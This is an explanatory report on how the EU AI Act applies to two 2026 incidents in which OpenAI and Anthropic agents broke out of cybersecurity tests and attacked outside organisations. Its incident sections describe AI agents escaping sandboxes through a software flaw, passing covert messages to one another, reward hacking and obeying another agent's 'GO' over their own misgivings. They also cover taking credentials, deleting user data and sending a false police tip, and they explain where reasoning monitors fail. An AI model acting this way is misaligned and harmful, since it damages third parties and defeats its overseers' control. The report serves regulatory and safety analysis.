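# The EU AI Office's October 2026 information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the Hugging Face hack

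## What the AI Act already required of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 14 October 2026, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Union was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic, the American companies behind ChatGPT and Claude, over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. An agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task over many steps with tools such as a command line or a browser. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) recounts the two incidents, which happened that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the makers of such models, had sent both companies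 requests for information, as Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, disclosed at a summit in Dublin. The victims had no part in the tests, so the case matters even to people who will never use either company's products. It is also an early trial of whether the AI Act, which was written mainly for AI on the market, can deal with AI that does damage during a laboratory's own work. Lawyers dispute that it can, Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

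### Which models and which companies

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it governs AI systems, meaning finished products such as a program that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers the general-purpose AI models on which companies build such products. Article 3 defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can become part of many different systems, regardless of how the company releases it. The definition excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and much of the later argument about the two companies depends on the wording of that exception.

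The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model contains no number, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give an indicative one. A model will normally count if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. That is about the computing needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model trained with ten times as much computing is still excluded if it is good only at chess, or only at turning speech into text. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

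The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company that builds a model, or has someone else build it, and places it on the market under its own name or brand, even for free. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether as a download or through an interface that customers' software can call. The European Commission's *General FAQ* also includes models that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect people's rights in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, but foreign companies that place a model on the EU market are also providers, and must appoint a representative established in the EU before doing so.

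The Act sets stricter rules for the most capable models, which it classes as general-purpose models with systemic risk. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer of a model to the businesses and people who use it. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed what the most advanced models have shown, so the threshold rises as models improve.

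Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model enters this tier if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes high-impact capabilities once training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, did not change this threshold. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will cross it, which can happen before training has finished because companies plan their computing well in advance. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but not on the grounds that its safeguards have removed the risk. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risk, and the provider is required to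 have the safeguards anyway.

There has been little doubt that both companies have models in this tier. A statement by the independent experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code from July 2025, gives OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples, and both companies have released far stronger models since. The experts had assumed that the stricter duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. They worried that the computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models far less capable than the most advanced ones.

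National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but only the Commission can enforce its rules for general-purpose models, which it does through the AI Office. The office is part of the Commission, and in law any reference to it is a reference to the Commission. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) presents the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who serve two-year terms and advise the office on general-purpose models and their risks. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), a simple majority of the panel can send the office a formal alert about a systemic risk.

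### The four duties of Article 55

The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk.

The first obligation is to evaluate the model, using standardised methods that reflect the state of the art. This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. The summer's incidents grew out of work of this general kind. Stegmüller writes in *Hugging-Face-Hack* that the AI Office's questions concern security incidents in cybersecurity tests. A regulator cannot simply ask for less testing, because the Act obliges companies to find out what their models can do, and it is hard to learn how well a model breaks into computers without letting it try.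 Article 55 contains no rules on how to build the test environment.

Providers must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including the sources of those risks, that may stem from a model's development, placing on the market or use. The European Commission interprets "development" broadly. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives it its general abilities, and the provider must keep assessing and mitigating risks from then on. Lawyers disagree about how this fits with the exception for models still in research.

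Third, a provider must track and document serious incidents, and report the relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to Recital 115 in the Act's preamble, this duty also covers development, since it arises when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident".

Finally, the provider must ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The obvious danger is theft of the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The wording is less clear on whether the provider must also keep the model itself from getting out. The voluntary code helps a little, since its definition of insider threats includes AI models and specifically covers a model copying its own weights out of storage. That description fits less well when an agent leaves a test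 to attack someone else but its weights stay where they are. The duty to mitigate systemic risks seems to fit that case better.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) a serious incident is an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- the death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
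- the infringement of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The legislators wrote this list with AI systems in mind, while Article 55 is about models, and the list does not mention a break-in at another company. The European Commission addressed both problems in its guidelines. It applies the four kinds of harm to general-purpose models too. It also considers that the reporting duty covers serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure, including cyberattacks and the removal of the model's parameters, whether by an intruder or by the model itself, because such events may bear on the duties to mitigate systemic risks and to protect the model.

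A company could contest this reading, because the guidelines are not binding and cyberattacks "related to the model" might mean only attacks on the model. But the Commission ties the point to the duty on systemic risks as well as the duty on cybersecurity, which makes more sense if attacks by a model count too. The AI Office also might not need the wider reading. A break-in that wrecked the victim's systems could amount to serious harm to property, and one that exposed personal data could infringe EU law that protects a fundamental right. Either argument would depend on what damage the agents did.

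### The Code of Practice and its deadlines

The Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines in days, where the AI Act says only "without undue delay." Independent experts drafted the voluntary code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists both OpenAI and Anthropic as signatories. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the safety and security chapter is specific to models with systemic risk, and it is the only chapter that Elon Musk's xAI signed.

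Signing the code changes how a company shows that it complies, but the legal duty still comes from Article 55. Breaking a commitment under the code is therefore strong evidence against a company, but not automatically a breach of the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, in which the member states sit, have confirmed that the code is adequate for showing compliance. The Commission focuses on whether signatories keep to the code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A company that has not signed must prove compliance another way, for instance by comparing its own measures with the code's, and may get more requests for information.

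The safety chapter contains ten commitments. A signatory first adopts a framework that sets out which risks it will accept, what safeguards it needs at each level of risk, and who is responsible. Before it places a model on the market, it identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It also runs lighter evaluations throughout the model's life, at points it chooses in advance, such as after a given amount of training or when the model gains new ways to act.

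Commitment 9 covers serious incidents. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the (self-)exfiltration of model weights | 5 days |
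| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The second row is the relevant one for the Hugging Face hack. The deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach is shorter than for a death, which may seem surprising, but a breach can spread while the company is still writing its report. The wording is also broader than that of the guidelines. It covers any serious breach that the company's model led to, including an attack on an outsider, so signatories will find it hard to argue that they never promised to report one. They must report a breach even if they only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused it.

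The deadlines apply "save in exceptional circumstances". They start when a company learns of an incident, so one that discovers a break-in two months late still has five days from the discovery to report it. To make up for this, signatories commit to looking for incidents, including in police and media reports, on social media and in research papers.

The first report has to cover the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and its role, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The root cause analysis can follow later and should describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and the final report is due within 60 days of the resolution. If several similar incidents happen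 in the meantime, the company may include them in the same report, but the first incident's deadlines still apply. A report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Commission has had a form for these reports since 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

Outsiders will have trouble checking whether a company met its five-day deadline. The code's commitment to publish covers summaries of frameworks and of model reports but doesn't mention incident reports, and the Act's confidentiality rules cover whatever the AI Office receives.

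### When the duties began to apply

The duties in Chapter V have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission treats everything a provider later develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, so a version released in 2026 could in principle have the later deadline if it descends from a model that was on the market before August 2025.

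For newer models, the duties applied a year before the Commission could enforce them. Its powers to demand information, test models, order measures and impose fines began only on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* calls the time before that a grace period, which is accurate for penalties. But the duties were binding throughout, as the Commission had stated in its guidelines.

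OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. If the Act covers the attack at all, the duty to report it already applied, but nobody could yet enforce that duty. The guidelines provide for fines from 2 August 2026 against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". That wording seems to cover a provider that still had not reported in August. It is less clear whether it covers one that reported in July but missed the five-day deadline.

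## July 2026: OpenAI's agents leave a test and attack Hugging Face

Three French entrepreneurs founded Hugging Face in New York in 2016, and it has an office in Paris. Developers use the site to share AI models, datasets and small applications. Many companies download a model there instead of building their own, and their software may fetch it again each time they install or update a product. Anyone who could secretly alter a popular model could therefore affect many businesses at once. Companies also keep private models and data in their accounts.

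On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its production infrastructure, the computers that run its live service. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own and had been trying to pass a test.

Most of the evidence about OpenAI's side comes from OpenAI. Digital SME, a European association of small technology firms, soon pointed out that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. Hugging Face then published a detailed timeline on 28 July, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, which the software developer Willison (2026) described as a crash course in modern attacks. It draws on Hugging Face's own logs and on logs that the agents left on an outside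 server. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI contributed to the timeline, so the two companies' accounts are not fully independent.

### The test and the two models

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find weaknesses in software and turn them into working attacks. To solve a task, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. OpenAI uses results like these to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, because the filters would have hidden what the models could do.

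The agents worked in isolated virtual machines with no direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package store made by JFrog. OpenAI hosted this copy itself, and it could fetch packages from the internet for the agents.

Two models took part in the attack on Hugging Face. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, most of the activity came from an internal research model that only a few employees used. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to cooperate with other agents. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 earlier in July, after a delay that the US government had requested on security grounds. Digital SME noted that it was available in Europe. In the test, GPT-5.6 Sol had fewer safeguards than the version customers get.

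In its first disclosure, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the stronger model "an even more capable pre-release model", which suggested a coming product. A week later the company added that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. This could help OpenAI legally, because the AI Act has an exception for models in research. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. One agent running Sol repeated an attack that a different agent had worked out and ran code on a Hugging Face server. Another agent running Sol copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

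### From the test environment to Hugging Face

By 8 July, agents had found a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and were using it to reach the internet. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they also used Artifactory to leave each other messages, in which they shared discoveries, passwords and tools, and divided up the work.

On 9 July an agent took over a customer's application on the servers of Modal, a cloud computing company. The agents later used the application as a base for the attack. Modal has confirmed that its own platform was not compromised. On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had accidentally exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on the message board.

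The intrusion itself began on 11 July. Agents uploaded datasets that exploited weaknesses in how Hugging Face processes uploaded files. This first gave them secrets from the company's servers and later let them run their own commands there. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

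Both companies explain the attack as cheating. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might host the ExploitGym solutions and went to get them. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The difficulty of the test made the cheating worse. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

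OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary that accompanied the technical report, reports that most of the agents already had the right flag, which they had worked out from public code. They had also read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that the grader would check whether they had used the intended weakness to get the flag. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the days the agents spent attacking Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

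Some agents recognised that they were outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and carried on. Others refused to take part. Nobody at OpenAI was reading the agents' reasoning at the time. This evidence makes it hard to describe the attack as a simple malfunction, though it doesn't show intent in the sense that a court might look for.

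### How long it lasted and what the agents reached

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions that the agents took between the early hours of 9 July and the afternoon of 13 July, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). Those four and a half days include the preparation on the Modal customer's application. The agents were inside Hugging Face's own systems for about two and a half days, which fits OpenAI's dates of 11 to 13 July.

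In its first statement, Hugging Face reported unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials. OpenAI's later list is longer:

- The agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets, and took full control of at least one server.
- They collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's private network and its internal messaging system, along with dozens of keys to other companies' services.
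- They downloaded four private code repositories.
- They copied private data, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account that belonged to CyberGym, a test related to ExploitGym.

An agent also changed code in a private repository and proposed adopting the change, but the change never reached the live product. This agrees with Hugging Face's statement that it had found no tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and that its published software was clean. The companies that depend on the site therefore avoided the worst outcome, an altered model or package that spreads to everyone who downloads it. The agents had gained much of the access that a human attacker would want in order to do this, but apparently looked for test answers instead.

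The agents also used other people's accounts. In its 28 July update, OpenAI said the incident involved four accounts on four other services, and that other tests had involved a few more. It described the agents' access to two of the four as read-only. The agents used the third to relay traffic and the fourth to store data.

### What is known about customers in the EU

Very little is public about this, although it matters to the Commission, whose case on systemic risk depends on effects in the EU.

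On 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether the attack had affected any customer or partner data, and promised to contact anyone affected. By the end of the month it had concluded that the agents had accessed customer content in only five datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. The only customer records the agents had read were technical data about search queries. Neither company has given a breakdown by country of the datasets' owners or the people who made the queries.

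If the owners all turned out to be American researchers, the direct harm in the EU could be close to nothing, and the Commission would have to rely on harm that could have happened. That may be enough for systemic risk, where foreseeable harm counts, because it is easy to foresee an intruder with administrator access at Hugging Face harming European companies. Potential harm is less useful for establishing a duty to report, for which the Commission would need either its broader reading of "serious incident" or actual harm to Hugging Face itself.

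### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the break-in. Its monitoring system uses a language model to sort through security signals, and a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. The company wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", and the recovered actions stop on Monday 13 July. The agents had done most of their work over the weekend. As one of its improvements, Hugging Face announced that serious alerts would now reach a staff member within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that they had not done so before.

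Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. OpenAI's agents had been working without such safeguards. The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on their own computers.

According to the technical report, OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own network on 19 July, six days after the attack had ended and three days after Hugging Face had made it public. This partly supports two conflicting accounts of the discovery. On 21 July OpenAI wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* relays a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI did not know what had happened until Hugging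 Face published its post.

OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer, and its first response to the post was to ask, on 17 July, whether the attack had affected its own data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July.) The alert two days later concerned an attack on OpenAI's own research network and was not directly related to Hugging Face. Agents had gained administrator access to a cluster on the network. Some of them ran on another internal model, from the same family as OpenAI's forthcoming Astra.

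OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered the connection on 20 July. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in, and that it had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server during its investigation. OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement the next day.

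Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, has since been conciliatory. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes him as saying he strongly believes there was "no malicious intent" at OpenAI.

### The warning signs OpenAI missed

OpenAI had seen similar behaviour for almost two months. On 8 May an agent that could not open some linked files in a spreadsheet task tried to reach the internet by attacking Artifactory, but failed. Within days other agents were using Artifactory to leave notes, and by 26 May they had found a way through it to the internet. That day agents also used six exposed credentials for strangers' Hugging Face accounts, and created a repository and an application on the site to relay their traffic. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity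 led to the July attack.

In late May, an internal team noticed the messages and some of the unauthorised internet access, but this information did not reach the leaders who later had to respond to the security incidents.

OpenAI had a clearer chance to stop the test on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Staff traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run, which were using Artifactory to exchange messages and get into other systems. The on-call responders advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of Artifactory brought it down. Investigating staff found that someone or something had taken administrator control of it. They took it offline, blocked the flaw they knew of and rebuilt it. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

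OpenAI concedes that some of these signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The failure it describes is mostly organisational. The security staff who handled the outage treated it as a compromised server and repaired the server. The people who had seen agents communicating secretly might have asked why the models were behaving this way, but the two groups had not combined what they knew.

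This may be the most damaging part of OpenAI's account under the AI Act. Agents had already escaped through the same third-party software in May and taken control of it in June, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the July attack, even if the flaw itself was unknown. By then, the duty to mitigate systemic risks had also applied for almost a year.

### What OpenAI changed

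On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model that had led the attack. It also removed Artifactory from the test environment and paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, for the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

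OpenAI's longer-term changes include banning direct and indirect internet access in high-risk tests and placing independent barriers around them so that one flaw does not expose the whole network. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them.

The change OpenAI emphasises most is monitoring the models' chain of thought, the reasoning they write before they act. It had already done this for much of its other work, but not for these tests. It now requires this monitoring for every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. Staff receive serious alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that this system would have alerted its security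 team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters, who works at the think tank cep, objects that spotting bad behaviour in one agent's reasoning is different from raising a useful alarm across millions of such records. OpenAI made its estimate in hindsight, when it knew what the dangerous behaviour looked like. OpenAI's own account of June also gives the objection some support, since an alarm went off, staff correctly traced the cause, and the test continued. The new rule on pausing addresses that problem more directly than the monitoring does.

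OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate the technical findings. It also brought in METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, to investigate the models' behaviour. They published a separate report on 26 August.

### The notice to the AI Office

OpenAI also reported the attack to the AI Office. Euractiv confirmed this in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, but said that OpenAI had not reported some other incidents involving its agents. Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

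The notice suggests that OpenAI did not regard the attack as wholly outside the Act, even though it happened during an internal test. Küsters thinks the company could have argued that the Act did not apply, because Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider this incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

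OpenAI may have sent the notice without accepting that the Act covers an incident caused by a research prototype alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was on the market, so OpenAI could say that it reported the attack because of that model. Its commitments under the Code of Practice gave it another reason to report, and it may also have done so simply as a precaution. Still, OpenAI would now find it awkward to argue that the AI Office has no right to ask about the attack at all.

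Whether the notice met the code's five-day deadline depends on when OpenAI became aware of a reportable incident.

| Possible starting point | What staff at OpenAI knew | Five days later |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May, or soon after | Agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | 31 May |
| 5 July | Someone or something had taken administrator control of Artifactory during cyber tests | 10 July |
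| 19 July | Agents were behind suspicious activity on OpenAI's network | 24 July |
| 20 July | The agents had probably attacked Hugging Face | 25 July |

The five-day reporting period for the attack on Hugging Face most naturally starts on 20 July, when OpenAI learned that its agents were probably involved. The date of OpenAI's notice is not public. The best evidence for it comes from *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, an article of uncertain origin. It quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission of incidents "bilaterally before they become public". If that is accurate and covers this case, OpenAI told the Commission by 21 July, well within that period. However, an informal warning might not count as the initial report that the code requires.

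The earlier dates are more awkward for OpenAI because its agents compromised its own infrastructure in June by taking over Artifactory, which the Commission's guidelines may make reportable. OpenAI could answer that the harm stayed inside the company and that its staff fixed the problem within two days. But if OpenAI had sent the AI Office a report by 10 July, the office would have had it at least a day before agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

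## Anthropic's models gain access to outside organisations during tests

OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to check whether its own models had done anything similar. On 23 July, its staff began reviewing the records of 141,006 cybersecurity test runs. That day they found signs that Claude had reached the internet, and Anthropic stopped all such tests. By the next day they had identified three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. Anthropic made the incidents public on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The two organisations it had been able to contact by then had not noticed the break-ins, which might therefore never have been discovered without the search.

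Anthropic has not named the organisations. As with the Hugging Face attack, most of the evidence comes from the company whose models did the damage. However, Anthropic has published the transcript of one case and signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks.

### A simulation with an open internet connection

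All the incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises set in fictional scenarios, where Claude had to find a hidden flag, as in ExploitGym. Irregular, an outside company that builds such tests for Anthropic, made these exercises. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but didn't say which systems it was allowed to attack.

A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the machines connected to the internet. Neither company noticed until the July search, although the earliest known case dates from January. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone monitoring it to intervene. Anthropic concedes that checking the connections beforehand, or monitoring the logs during the tests, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The models had been through their normal safety training but ran without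 the filters and monitoring that Anthropic adds for customers.

### The four cases

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After failing against the intended target, it found a real company with almost the same name and attacked that company's live application. This happened in four runs. In July Anthropic reported that the model had taken credentials and reached several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic added in its longer assessment of 9 September that in the most aggressive run the model downloaded all the users' email addresses, retrieved chat histories and deleted a user's account. Anthropic quotes reasoning in which the model counted 433 users and called them real.

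In the case that worries Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. The model spent most of the session trying to register an account there, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. PyPI removed the package within about an hour, but 15 outside systems had already installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter that company's live database.

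An internal research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment automatically shut that machine down after 24 hours. The model searched the internet for it, scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into systems unrelated to the test. It downloaded files and installed a script for controlling one system remotely. It stopped after recognising the name of a real company. Anthropic did not intend this model for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

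Anthropic's July search missed a fourth case, from January 2026, because it had skipped a set of transcripts. Staff found the transcripts in August while gathering material for METR. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's test software prevented it. The model tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into a third party's machine, gained administrator access, collected more credentials and read one person's personal information. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other cases as serious.

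### Anthropic revises its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test set-up was more at fault than the models' dispositions. Claude had been told that nothing was real, and it repeated this throughout its written reasoning. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September. It now finds that the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and that they pursued their task recklessly.

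The change is based largely on experiments with the transcripts. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and they classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised that the evidence came from real systems in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also replayed parts of the transcript with stronger hints that the internet was real. With these hints, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it continued about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route.

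The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism, also looks less reassuring now. When Anthropic replayed that moment many times, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. Opus 4.7 generally accepted that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. It mostly stopped when there were clear signs that it had no permission.

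These replays are imperfect, because a model that starts from a half-finished attack may just continue it, and Anthropic used other AI models to grade many of the results. But Anthropic had strong reasons to prefer its July explanation, which makes its retreat from it more credible.

Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. The monitors that block actions as they happen caught them reliably, but a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Monitoring of reasoning is weakest when a model has reasoned its way to a false belief. This also matters for OpenAI, which has made such monitoring the main part of its response to the Hugging Face attack.

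Anthropic had announced the live monitors on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. They end a test and alert a person when a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also reassigned teams, which had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so roughly 30% of the time.

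### The October report on unintended actions

On 9 October Anthropic published more cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade its web tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember someone who matched the description.

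Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four break-ins, with minimal real-world impact. It notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

The suspension is a blunt measure that makes tests less realistic. In July Anthropic called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism that internet access gives a test against the risks, and for now it has chosen safety. The suspension applies to evaluations, but the report also covers Anthropic's internal use of Claude. For a regulator, the October cases weaken the idea that the problem is limited to hacking exercises, where the model is told to attack something.

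### Breaking out and being let out

The law firm Lowenstein said the July disclosures, two in nine days, showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical but did not establish an industry pattern. The two companies' incidents differ in ways that could affect how the AI Office treats them.

OpenAI's agents used a previously unknown flaw to get past controls meant to isolate them. In July Anthropic stressed that Claude had gone through an open path. The difference is slightly less clear in Anthropic's September account, because Mythos 5 got online with credentials it had found during the task, and the research model got online through the machines it was supposed to attack. Still, Anthropic found no deliberate attempt to escape.

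OpenAI's case is more worrying as evidence of how dangerous the models are, because agents that can defeat one company's barrier may be able to defeat another's. Anthropic may look more careless, because it relied on a barrier that did not exist, which a fairly simple check would have revealed. OpenAI had built a barrier, though it kept using it after agents had got through in May. Anthropic also can't easily shift the blame to Irregular, because the duties of Article 55 fall on the provider of the model. Anthropic has said it is approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its own.

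### Whether the models recognised real targets

At least some of OpenAI's agents knew that they were attacking real infrastructure. Among Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 recognised a real company but assumed that it had permission, while Mythos 5 kept concluding that everything was simulated.

If a model attacks outside organisations only because its instructions misled it, sealed test environments and clearer instructions could be enough to mitigate the risk. But if it carries on despite good evidence that its target is real, it has a fault that could remain when it is released as a product, and the AI Office would have reason to ask about its training as well as its test environment. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that the company's production guardrails would have detected the attack as unsafe, and Anthropic found that the filters on its model Claude Fable 5 would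 have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. These findings are of little help for tests deliberately run without such product safeguards.

Anthropic's change of mind also shows that first reports can mislead. An official who closed the case in early August would have recorded a badly configured test and missed the problem with the models.

### Scale and harm

The attack on Hugging Face was larger and better organised than Anthropic's four incidents, with many agents working together. Anthropic's incidents involved seven runs, and in each run a single copy of Claude worked alone. The difference matters because the Act's definition of systemic risk requires effects that can spread at scale, and cooperating agents inside a central platform fit that description more easily than isolated break-ins at a few organisations.

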